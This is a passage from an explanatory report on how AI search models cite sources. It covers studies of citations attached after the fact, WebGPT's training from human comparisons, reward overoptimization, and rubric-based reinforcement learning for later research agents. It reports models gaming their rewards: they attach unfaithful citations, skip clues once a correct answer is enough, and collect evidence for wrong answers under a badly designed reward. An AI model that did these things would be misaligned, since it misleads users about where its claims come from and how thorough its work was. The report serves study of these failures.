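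Later tools leave more of the checking to the reader. A link to a page shows that the page existed when the search tool retrieved it, but not which passage supports the statement. A range of lines would identify the passage. OpenAI tells users to open the source and check whether it supports the statement.

### Citations attached after the fact

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues gave the third and fourth questions separate names. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. A citation is *correct* if the document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if, in addition, the model retrieved the document and the document causally affected the statement. If someone altered the relevant fact in the document, a model that had relied on it should either change its statement or reach the same statement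 by another route.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model got the answer from the document. If the model already had the answer and then searched for a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call *post-rationalization*. When that search is careless, the model may also cite a document that doesn't support the answer, such as one that mentions only Berlin's nightlife.

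Someone who just wants to know the capital of Germany has no reason to care whether the model used the page it cites, because a reliable page confirms the answer either way. Such faithfulness matters more when the source is hard to check, as with a long legal judgment or a technical medical paper, because the reader then takes the citation as evidence of how the model reached its conclusion.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and then search for documents that support it. Wallat and colleagues class all such citations as unfaithful, because the documents had no part in producing the answer. Other systems, including the gpt-oss models, cite as they write, which makes faithfulness possible but does not guarantee it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets and found a consistent trade-off between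 how much of an answer the citations covered and how often they were correct. Retrieval quality mattered most in both approaches. A developer who cares only about correct citations may therefore have good reasons to add them afterwards.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model that cites as it writes also post-rationalizes. They used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to give grounded answers. The model first answered a question from five retrieved passages. The researchers then copied a few words from a cited statement into a different passage and asked the question again. The originally cited passage usually remained available. If the model now cited the altered passage for the same statement, they took this as a sign that it was matching words.

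In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about him. The researchers then added just four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

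The table compares the two models on questions from the same dataset, Natural Questions. It shows how often each model cited the altered passage.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage that the answer had cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| A passage unrelated to the question | 12% | 10.8% |

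The two columns are not strictly comparable, because Wallat and colleagues counted only the new answers in which the old statement reappeared, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. That would explain some of the gap in the first row, but probably not most of it. Cohere's procedure may explain more. The model decides which documents to cite, writes an answer without citations and then writes a version with them, which makes it easy to attach citations to a finished text. The 13.0% in the second row is based on only 69 statements.

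Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same passage without planted words, a control that the original study lacked. They subtracted this rate from the rate with planted words to isolate the effect of the planting. The control made little difference to the figures in the table, but it showed that a looser way of counting is misleading. If any citation of the altered passage counts, wherever it occurs in the answer, passages that the model had already cited for something else score between 79% and 90%. The same passages score 100% without planted words, because the researchers had selected them for being cited, so the high scores don't measure post-rationalization.

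The rate also varied with the material. It was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, but only 2.9% on a set that used ordinary web pages, which are closer to what ChatGPT reads. The answers based on web pages were also longer, and the study could not separate the effect of length from that of the source.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more basic problem with the test, which is that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer from the passages could legitimately cite it. This defence is weak in the Ledger case, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names the role. In other cases the fragment might contain the whole fact, and nobody has checked by hand how often it does. The percentages are better read as a measure of how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage than as the share of citations that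 models invent after the fact.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other teams had trained from the Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model by a detectable margin, and one did slightly worse on the web-page questions. The study could have detected an improvement of about seven percentage points. Because it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training, it cannot rule out a benefit in normal use.

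van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, simple questions such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less inclined to open a citation bracket. This method, known as activation patching, shows which parts of the model affect the decision.

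The decision to cite a document depended on many parts of the model working together. An important early step was noticing that a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss concluded that the model may decide whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, and may rely on shallow cues to do so. When they strengthened the parts they had identified, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed.

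This evidence comes from one small model that read one short document at a time. On questions that required several documents, the model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the same parts raised that rate to 2.4%, so most of what determines citation in harder cases remains unexplained.

None of these experiments used an OpenAI model. Outsiders could run the planting test on one, because it requires only control over the passages in the prompt, but only OpenAI can examine the internals of the models behind ChatGPT. The test would also have practical value, because if a few matching words can attract a citation, a website owner could try to get cited by repeating phrases an answer is likely to contain. ChatGPT's search would still have to rank the page highly enough for the model to see it.

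## How WebGPT was trained on human comparisons of referenced answers

OpenAI's researchers trained WebGPT in two stages. They first trained GPT-3 to copy people using the text browser, then used people's judgements of its answers to improve them.

### The questions and the data

Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations, which record each command a person used in the browser to answer a question, and comparisons, which record a person's judgment of two answers to the same question. Nearly all the questions came from the Reddit forum ELI5.

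| Source of the questions | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 5,711 | 21,068 |
| ELI5 answers by another model, to be fact-checked | 67 | 185 |
| TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions | 143 | 134 |
| ARC, multiple-choice school science | 126 | 161 |
| Questions from people trying out the model | 162 | 0 |
| Total | 6,209 | 21,548 |

A demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of browsing and 3,600 hours of judging. The researchers hired 56 contractors, most of them with a university degree, and paid them by the hour. Five of the contractors produced about half the data, so WebGPT learned largely from the habits and tastes of very few people.

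### What a rater did

Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its references. If the question made no sense or should not be answered, they could flag it, which ended the comparison. Otherwise, they rated the references and marked the claims in both answers. They then compared the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, the usefulness of the better and worse supported information, and coherence, and gave an overall verdict.

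Raters compared answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions asked them to use their judgement for the overall verdict but gave a rough order of priority: unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, whether it added anything else helpful, how coherent it was and whether it had citation errors, and finally how much of it was irrelevant.

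The researchers used only the overall verdict in training, and they simplified it by merging "much better" with "better". Ten minutes of annotation therefore produced one of three training labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie.

Raters often disagreed. The researchers judged about 100 pairs themselves and gave the same pairs to every contractor. Contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. These rates are about normal for this kind of work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project whose method WebGPT followed, reported that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time. More expertise would not necessarily have helped. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023),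 which reused WebGPT's comparisons to test automatic metrics, found that its expert annotators could frequently disagree.

### Copying the demonstrators

The first training method was behaviour cloning. For each step of a demonstration, the model received the written summary of the browser's state and learned to predict the command the person had issued. GPT-3 could not have used the browser without this stage, because it had not learned the format of valid commands. The researchers trained models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

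Cloning rewards a model for resembling the demonstrator rather than for answering well. Stiennon and colleagues had explained that in summarization, the training objective treats a made-up fact and a slightly unusual word choice as the same kind of error, and the model learns to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Nakano and colleagues therefore doubted that cloning alone would take a model far beyond human performance.

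### The reward model and its formula

The researchers built the reward model from the cloned model by replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Its input was the question, the answer, and the quoted passages with their page titles and domains. It could learn to detect that a quote didn't support a claim or that a domain was dubious, but it couldn't open the pages, so it couldn't detect that a quote left out relevant context from the article.

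The number is a score of the kind chess players know as an Elo rating, where the difference between two scores gives the probability that one side beats the other. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, then

`P(raters prefer A to B) = sigmoid(a − b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))`

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The sigmoid of the difference, 1, is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The researchers treated a tie as half a win for each answer.

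| Rater's verdict | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | −ln 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B is better | −ln 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Tie | ½ × 0.31 + ½ × 1.31 | 0.81 |

If the rater chose A, the loss is small and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is large and training moves them strongly in the opposite direction. If the rater called it a tie, training moves the scores closer together, because the loss for a tie is lowest (about 0.69) when they are equal.

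The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.2. No particular score means "true" or "well supported". The better of two bad answers to the same question gets the higher score, and a false answer that raters tend to like also gets a high score.

The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its number of parameters raised it by about 0.4%. However, each additional comparison took a person ten minutes.

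### Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting

The researchers used the reward model in two ways, one of which was reinforcement learning. WebGPT searched the web, collected references and wrote an answer, and the reward model scored the result. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusted WebGPT to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

The model received a score only at the end of each run, after as many as 100 browsing actions. How it wrote its answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than how it browsed, even though browsing took many more steps. The researchers therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each run, which roughly halved the number of runs needed.

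A model that chases a score can find odd answers that the reward model overrates. To discourage this, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted from its cloned starting point. Stiennon and colleagues give the general form:

`reward = score − β × ln(p_new / p_cloned)`

Here p_new is the probability that the new model, the one being trained, gives to the text it has produced, and p_cloned is the probability that the cloned model gives to the same text. β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.02 for WebGPT. If the cloned model gives a word a probability of 10% and the new model gives it 50%, the ratio is 5, its logarithm is 1.61 and the penalty is about 0.03 points. The penalties add up over all the commands and the answer.

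According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to stop the model from settling on a single way of answering and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

The researchers also stopped training early. For the largest model, they stopped at an average drift of about 12 nats per run (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm in the formula). At that point, the new model was typically about 160,000 times as likely as the cloned model to produce the text of one of the new model's runs. This ratio builds up over the many words in a run, and the total penalty was only about 0.24 points.

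### Best-of-n

The other way of using the reward model required no further training. In best-of-n, also called rejection sampling, the cloned model attempts the same question *n* times and the system keeps the answer that scores highest. Answering a question with best-of-64 therefore takes 64 times as much computation as a single attempt.

The researchers found that a moderate amount of sampling was efficient for a fixed amount of computation. They chose best-of-4 for the smallest model, best-of-16 for the middle one and best-of-64 for the largest.

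The WebGPT researchers also needed to predict how well different values of *n*, the number of answers sampled per question, would do without paying raters to judge each one. The reward model's own scores would have been misleading, because picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers partly selects for answers whose scores are too high. So they trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to score the selected answers.

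Sampling 64 new answers for every estimate would have been wasteful, so they reused one batch. Suppose the cloned model has written four answers and the researchers want to estimate best-of-2. There are six possible pairs. The answer that the first reward model ranks highest wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none. The estimate is therefore the average of the second reward model's scores with weights of 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. In general, with N answers sorted from lowest to highest, the weight of the answer in position *i* is

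`C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)`

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. These predictions matched human preferences well up to best-of-64. Nakano and colleagues expected them to become too optimistic for much larger *n*, as the second reward model's errors would eventually matter too.

### Why best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 model's answers to the cloned model's 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, respectively, on the reward model's scale. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-n alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final models.

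Nakano and colleagues offered several possible explanations:

- Best-of-n used more computation for each question.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts the model could visit many more sites, and the reward model could judge what it had found with hindsight.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from cloned and best-of-n models, which may have made its scores more reliable for their answers.
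- Reinforcement learning depends on carefully chosen settings, and best-of-n does not.

The experiment did not separate these explanations. The size of the gain also depended on how well the researchers had tuned the cloned model. A better training length and sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks words) closed much of the gap they first saw between the cloned model and reinforcement learning.

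The third explanation concerns overoptimization, which happens when a model keeps raising its score while the quality of its answers falls. Two of WebGPT's authors later measured this directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They could then optimize against a small model and see what happened to the "true" score from the large one. It rose at first and later fell. With *d* as the square root of the drift in nats, the following formulas fitted the results well:

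`best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)`

`reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)`

In these formulas, α describes the initial gain and β (unrelated to the penalty above) describes how quickly overoptimization reduces that gain. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse.

Best-of-n drifts very little. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, ln n − (n − 1)/n, best-of-64 drifts by about 3.2 nats, compared with about 12 for WebGPT's reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods by drift, because reinforcement learning drifts much further for the same improvement, so the larger figure alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning had gone too far. When they compared the methods by the score that each was optimizing, the results looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached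 a slightly higher peak.

Their models followed written instructions and had no browser, so best-of-n could not gain from visiting more websites. I would give that difference and the extra computation more weight than any general weakness of reinforcement learning.

### WebGPT against human answers

The researchers compared answers from their best model, the 175-billion-parameter best-of-64 model, with two kinds of human answers and counted ties as half a win.

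| | Against the demonstrators | Against Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Written by contractors using the same browser | The highest-voted answers on ELI5 |
| References | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
| Raters and instructions | The detailed procedure used for training | New contractors with brief instructions |
| Share preferring WebGPT | 56% | 69% |

The 56% matters because WebGPT had been trained to imitate the demonstrators. Imitation alone would not normally push a model past 50%, though Nakano and colleagues noted that a model might get there by being more consistent than the people it copied. They took the result as a sign that human feedback was essential. OpenAI described the two sets of answers as similar in factual accuracy, so WebGPT's lead probably came from other qualities.

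The reward model's scale allows a rough estimate of how much the feedback added. On that scale, best-of-64 led the demonstrators by 0.24 points, equivalent to a 56% preference, and led the cloned model by 0.75 points. If the leads can be subtracted, the cloned model was about 0.51 points behind the demonstrators, and raters would have preferred its answers to theirs only about 37% of the time. The researchers did not report that comparison.

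For the Reddit comparison, the researchers wanted the opinions of ordinary readers, so they hired new raters who had never seen the detailed criteria. They also removed the citations, because Reddit answers seldom have any. The raters judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and could use a search engine to check claims. An answer that depended on the date counted as accurate if it had been true at any point in the previous ten years. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues had won only 23% of comparisons with the same Reddit answers, although it used much less computation.

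WebGPT's 69% preference rate against top-voted Reddit answers is more impressive than its 56% against human demonstrators' answers, but Nakano and colleagues trusted the 56% more, for four reasons. Raters find it hard to check an answer without references, even with a search engine. Brief instructions leave it unclear why a rater chose one answer over the other. WebGPT's style differed from Reddit's, so raters could still tell the answers apart without citations. People also go to Reddit's ELI5 forum for original, simple explanations, which the researchers had not asked WebGPT to write, and many questions there attract only a few careless replies.

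Those are good reasons, but the first comparison also has a weakness. Its raters applied the criteria that the reward model was trained to predict, and the system had 64 attempts to meet them while the demonstrator had one. The Reddit comparison at least shows that people who weren't given those criteria also liked the answers.

### TruthfulQA and two kinds of falsehood

Both comparisons measured preference. To measure truthfulness, the researchers used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which WebGPT endorsed using the power of thought to make wishes come true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which span 38 categories. Hilton was also one of WebGPT's lead authors.

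The test is based on a distinction between two kinds of falsehood. A *non-imitative falsehood* occurs when a model fails to learn something from its training data, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. A larger model should make fewer such mistakes. GPT-3 also wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, an *imitative falsehood* it learned from its training data because people often write this. A larger model may produce more of these because it learns its training data better.

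Lin and colleagues expected larger models to be less truthful, and the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models once again did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions caused the problem rather than the form of the questions.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. The test therefore also measures whether answers are informative.

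| | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers | 58% | 21% |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 75% | 54% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

GPT-3 declined to comment on 49% of the questions, which accounted for much of its 58%. WebGPT almost always tried to answer. On the mirror question, it wrote that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. WebGPT's share of true and informative answers also rose with model size, whereas GPT-3's did not.

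Some details of the test make the exact gaps uncertain. While writing the first 437 questions, Lin and colleagues dropped those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. WebGPT's researchers cut its answers to 50 tokens to suit a test of short answers, which accidentally left about 3% of the answers from the three WebGPT models empty. Empty answers counted as true but uninformative. The human score comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions, with a suggested two minutes for each. None of this could plausibly account for the whole gap between 21% and 54%, or between 54% and 87%.

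### Hallucinations, which the researchers did not measure directly

Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT also produced fewer non-imitative falsehoods than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions. These include most hallucinations, the problem that had motivated the project. They did not test this directly, because raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. Their evidence was indirect. Earlier research had found that retrieval reduces hallucination, and raters judged WebGPT to be about as accurate as the demonstrators. The second piece of evidence depends on the raters' ability to notice errors. Most of the false statements the researchers found in WebGPT's answers were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

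Trivia questions have known answers, so they offered a cleaner test of whether browsing helped with facts. The researchers let the cloned model browse and write its usual long answer, then used a second copy of GPT-3 to extract a short one. This got 69.5% of TriviaQA questions right, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 without WebGPT's output. On questions that did not overlap with the dataset's training questions or answers, the scores were 52.4% with WebGPT's output and 39.0% without it. Browsing clearly helped the model find facts, but scoring short answers doesn't measure how often it invents details in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

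### Leading questions and unstated assumptions

The researchers also tested whether the wording of a question affected WebGPT's answers. They wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, such as "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?". They marked an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims. Affirming questions tended to produce more inaccurate answers, but the researchers called the evidence suggestive because they had only 20 questions of each kind. WebGPT still rejected the false beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and larger models rejected them more often.

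In another small study, they asked the cloned model 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. Eight included a statement that there is no standard wedding, but in two of them the statement was only about American weddings. One of those two had the highest reward model score of all 64, so best-of-64 would have chosen it.

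## How later search models were trained: distillation, answer checking and rubrics

People trained WebGPT by demonstrating how to browse and then choosing between answers. OpenAI says other models do much of this work for its later search products, with one writing examples for the search model to copy and another grading the results. OpenAI's descriptions are brief, so most of the evidence on how such training affects citations comes from research groups that published their methods in full.

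### ChatGPT search learned from another model

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, it described the training in one sentence. The search model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic data, meaning data that software generates. Some of this data came from o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*. OpenAI did not give its reasons, but it probably wanted some of o1-preview's reasoning ability in a faster model, because reasoning models are slow and people expect a search engine to answer in seconds.

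Distillation resembles behaviour cloning, with a model in place of the human demonstrator. In both methods, the trained model copies the demonstrator's mistakes unless the developers remove them first. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe using distillation to train a research model with 8 billion parameters, whose code and data they released. They told GPT-5 to search and to support every nontrivial claim with a passage it had retrieved. They then discarded runs in the wrong format and, for short factual questions, runs with the wrong answer. About 16,000 runs remained, more than twice the number of WebGPT's human demonstrations.

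Training on these examples improved DR Tulu's citations. Shao and colleagues used another model to score them on 100 questions about scientific literature. Citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement) rose from 53.7% to 65.3%, and citation recall (the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations) rose from 40.3% to 51.6%. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how it filtered o1-preview's outputs or whether it checked their citations.

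### Deep research practised on graded tasks

OpenAI trained deep research with reinforcement learning on new sets of browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were more open-ended and came with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria for a good response. According to the system card, a reasoning model graded each response against the known answer or the rubric.

Isa Fulford and Edward Sun, two of the researchers, gave an example in *Deep Research in the OpenAI Forum*, a talk OpenAI (2025) published that March. The model has to find a paper that appeared between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a language processing conference. The first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. The model might write a program to collect the papers from those years, extract the authors' names and look up where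 each author worked at the time. This could take hundreds of steps, but a grader can quickly compare the model's answer with the correct title.

Training rewards correct answers, which reinforces the reasoning and tool use that led to them. Fulford said models trained this way learn to correct their own errors, try several strategies and break a problem into smaller steps.

OpenAI has not published the rubrics, so nobody outside the company knows whether they mentioned citations or how much weight they gave them. The best clue is an interview in *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Asked how OpenAI ensures the output is right, Fulford said the team tries to make citations correct during training, but the model can still make mistakes or trust a weak source. She did not say whether the team did this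 with a rubric item, a separate check or a careful choice of training data.

OpenAI may still use human preferences elsewhere in training. The system card describes how the company graded browsing tasks, but it does not give the full training history of the version of o3 that deep research started from. People's comparisons could have shaped that model's tone, helpfulness or handling of sensitive requests.

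These accounts date from early 2025 and may not fit the newer models that run deep research now. Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford* adds that the standard o3 model searches well because OpenAI trained it with the tools and browsing data it had developed for deep research. An AI model drafted that post from a podcast transcript, so the quotation is weaker evidence than the interview itself. If it is accurate, OpenAI had begun to build search training into its general models.

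### Why OpenAI trained the whole process at once

Many developers build a research agent by writing a fixed sequence of steps and calling a language model at some of them. Josh Tobin, who led deep research with Fulford, had tried this at a startup. He told Sequoia Capital that this approach quickly produced a prototype but failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions, because their developers had trained them on tasks that only looked similar.

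OpenAI instead trained deep research end to end, so that one score for the finished task shaped every decision the model made. Fulford argued that no script could be as flexible as a model that changes its plan in response to what it reads. She still recommended scripts for predictable work, and Tobin recommended them for enforcing strict rules, such as keeping a model away from a certain database.

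WebGPT's researchers left reinforcement learning out of their final system, but by 2025 it was OpenAI's main method for training deep research. The underlying model was far stronger by then, and a check against a known answer is harder to exploit than a reward model's score. When the task is to name a particular paper, persuasive writing can't make a wrong title correct, although the model may still guess or take a shortcut.

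Tobin summed up his case for end-to-end training as "you get what you optimize for". The same principle is a reason to worry about citations, because if the score depends only on the final answer, training will improve citations only when better ones happen to go with better answers.

### What changed from WebGPT's training signal

| | WebGPT | ChatGPT search, 2024 | Deep research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
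| Examples to copy | Human demonstrations | Synthetic data, some of it from o1-preview | Undisclosed |
| Who or what scores an answer | A reward model that learned from human comparisons | Undisclosed | A reasoning model |
| Standard for a good answer | What raters preferred | Undisclosed | A known answer or a rubric |
| What the scorer sees | The question, the answer and the quoted passages with their page titles and domains | Undisclosed | The response and the known answer or rubric; OpenAI does not specify whether it also sees the cited pages |
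| Whether sources affect the score | Yes, through the raters' overall verdict | Undisclosed | Unknown |

WebGPT's reward model also scored answers automatically, but it was trained on the judgments of people who had read the answers with their references. When the correct answer is already known, people only need to write the question, and software may be able to do that too.

### Two reports with the same answer

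Suppose two reports name the right EMNLP paper, so a check of the final answer gives each a score of 1. Report A cites the paper's own page and its authors' profiles, while Report B cites the conference's home page and a general article about neural networks, neither of which mentions the paper.

Now suppose the grader uses a rubric with five equally weighted items: the right title, the year, the affiliations of the first two authors, the affiliations of the other two, and citations that support these statements. Report A scores 1.0 and Report B scores 0.8.

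How much this difference matters depends on the other attempts at the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group:

`advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation`

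Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If A and B were the only attempts, the final-answer check would give both the same reward, so both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing. The rubric would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, which would push the model strongly towards good citations.

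The signal changes if the group also contains two less complete reports with good citations. Report C leaves out both sets of affiliations, and Report D leaves out those and the year.

| Report | Final-answer check | Rubric score | Advantage under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete, supporting citations | 1 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| B: complete, irrelevant citations | 1 | 0.8 | +0.45 |
| C: two items missing, supporting citations | 1 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
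| D: three items missing, supporting citations | 1 | 0.4 | −1.34 |

B now scores above average, so training makes it more likely, including its irrelevant citations. A rubric item on citations improves them less when the attempts also differ in other ways, which is usually the case with long reports.

The grader must also be able to detect that B's citations are irrelevant. Shao and colleagues gave their rubric grader the question, the response and one criterion at a time. With only that information, a grader can detect that a report contains citations but can't compare them with their sources, so it might give B full marks. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what its grader had access to, so even a published rubric wouldn't show how well the grader checked citations.

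### What happens when only the answer counts

Rewarding models for correct answers improves their answers. *Search-R1* (2025) trained two models to search while reasoning, using a simple reward based on the outcome. It reported average relative improvements of 41% for one and 20% for the other over retrieval systems built on the same models, with the same search method and training data.

When Shao and colleagues tested Search-R1 and other open research models on long questions, none produced citations. The models' developers had mostly trained them on questions with short answers. This shows that a model can get better at searching without learning to cite, but it doesn't show that the reward damages citations, because these models didn't usually cite sources before that training.

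Zhang and colleagues provide a better test, since their models cited sources from the start. They first trained two open Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, to imitate 832 successful runs by a stronger model. They then trained copies of each on 2,234 synthetic questions, in which a chain of clues leads to one answer. One copy earned a reward only for the right answer, while another could also earn part of its reward by supporting the clues with citations.

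The researchers then compared the versions of the larger model on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions about hard-to-find facts. They used only questions that every version could solve, and divided each into an average of 10.1 statements that the response should establish.

| Average per question | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only reward | Answer and citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
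| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Statements with everything they refer to named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Statements that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported statements that connect to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

With the answer-only reward, the number of supported statements fell by about 15%. The model had learned to work from the last few clues and skip the rest, since a correct answer earned the same reward either way. In the EMNLP example, it might find a paper whose last author worked at both Google and Brown and never check the third author.

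These shortcuts also hurt accuracy on longer searches. At the 64,000-token context length used in training, answer-only training raised the larger model's BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0%. At twice that length, it lowered the score from 20.5% to 18.9%. The version trained with the citation reward scored 17.9% and 24.8% at the two lengths, respectively.

The gap between the two trained versions overstates the gains in citation support. The version trained with the citation reward produced only 0.4 more supported statements per question than the model before reinforcement learning. The researchers also measured support by the same criteria they had used in the reward, although on different questions. Both trained versions still left at least a third of their statements unsupported on questions they had answered correctly.

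### How to put citations into the reward

Zhang and colleagues combined the answer check with the citation rubric in one formula:

`reward = (1 − α) × answer + α × answer × rubric`

The answer score is 1 or 0. The rubric score is the share of statements an attempt establishes, divided by the share established by the best attempt in the group. The rubric's weight, α, is 0.3, so a correct attempt that establishes half as many statements as the best one scores 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer scores 0, even if its citations are good.

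A statement counts only if the response names everything the statement refers to, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. Each condition prevents a different form of cheating. When the researchers dropped the third condition, the model learned to find people or things that fitted single clues but were unrelated to the answer. They also limited the grader to 20 cited web addresses so the model couldn't raise its score by citing a huge number of pages.

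The weight given to the rubric reward also affects performance. For the smaller model with the longer context, the BrowseComp score was 14.7% with no rubric reward, 17.5% at a weight of 0.3 and 17.0% at 0.5. When wrong answers could also earn rubric points, the score fell to 13.3%, lower than before reinforcement learning. So rewarding citations can improve a search model, but a badly designed reward trains it to collect evidence for wrong answers.

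This method needs questions that divide neatly into clues. For DR Tulu, which writes long reports on open-ended questions, Shao and colleagues used a separate citation reward. A model first divides the report into claims. For each claim it scores support as 1, 0.5 or 0 and relevance as 1 or 0, then combines them:

`claim score = 2 × support × relevance / (support + relevance)`

`citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that exist`

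If both support and relevance are 0, the claim scores 0. A claim that needs no citation and has none scores 1. For example, a report might make three claims, all citing real passages. The first passage fully supports its claim, the second is relevant but only partly supports its claim, and the third is irrelevant. The claims score 1, 0.67 and 0, an average of 0.56, and the citation reward is about 0.73.

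Under this formula, a report like B, with real but irrelevant citations, would still earn 0.4 because its sources exist. Neither part of the formula tests whether the model used a passage to reach its claim or attached it afterwards. In Khan and Bhuyan's tests, rewarding only the answer did not measurably reduce citations attached afterwards.

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its citation recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The researchers used the citation reward for only about 1,300 of the 4,000 training steps, so it may not explain all of the improvement. They switched it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the grading model slowed training dramatically. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because the citations had become worse.

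Shao and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison from step 650 to step 1,300. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it. They reasonably concluded that the rubrics were responsible for most of the improvement in overall quality. The comparison is weaker evidence about citations, because it combined them with other qualities and ended long before the decline that led the researchers to restore the reward. A model probably continues to cite well for a while after the reward stops, then gradually gets worse at it.

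### The case for automatic grading

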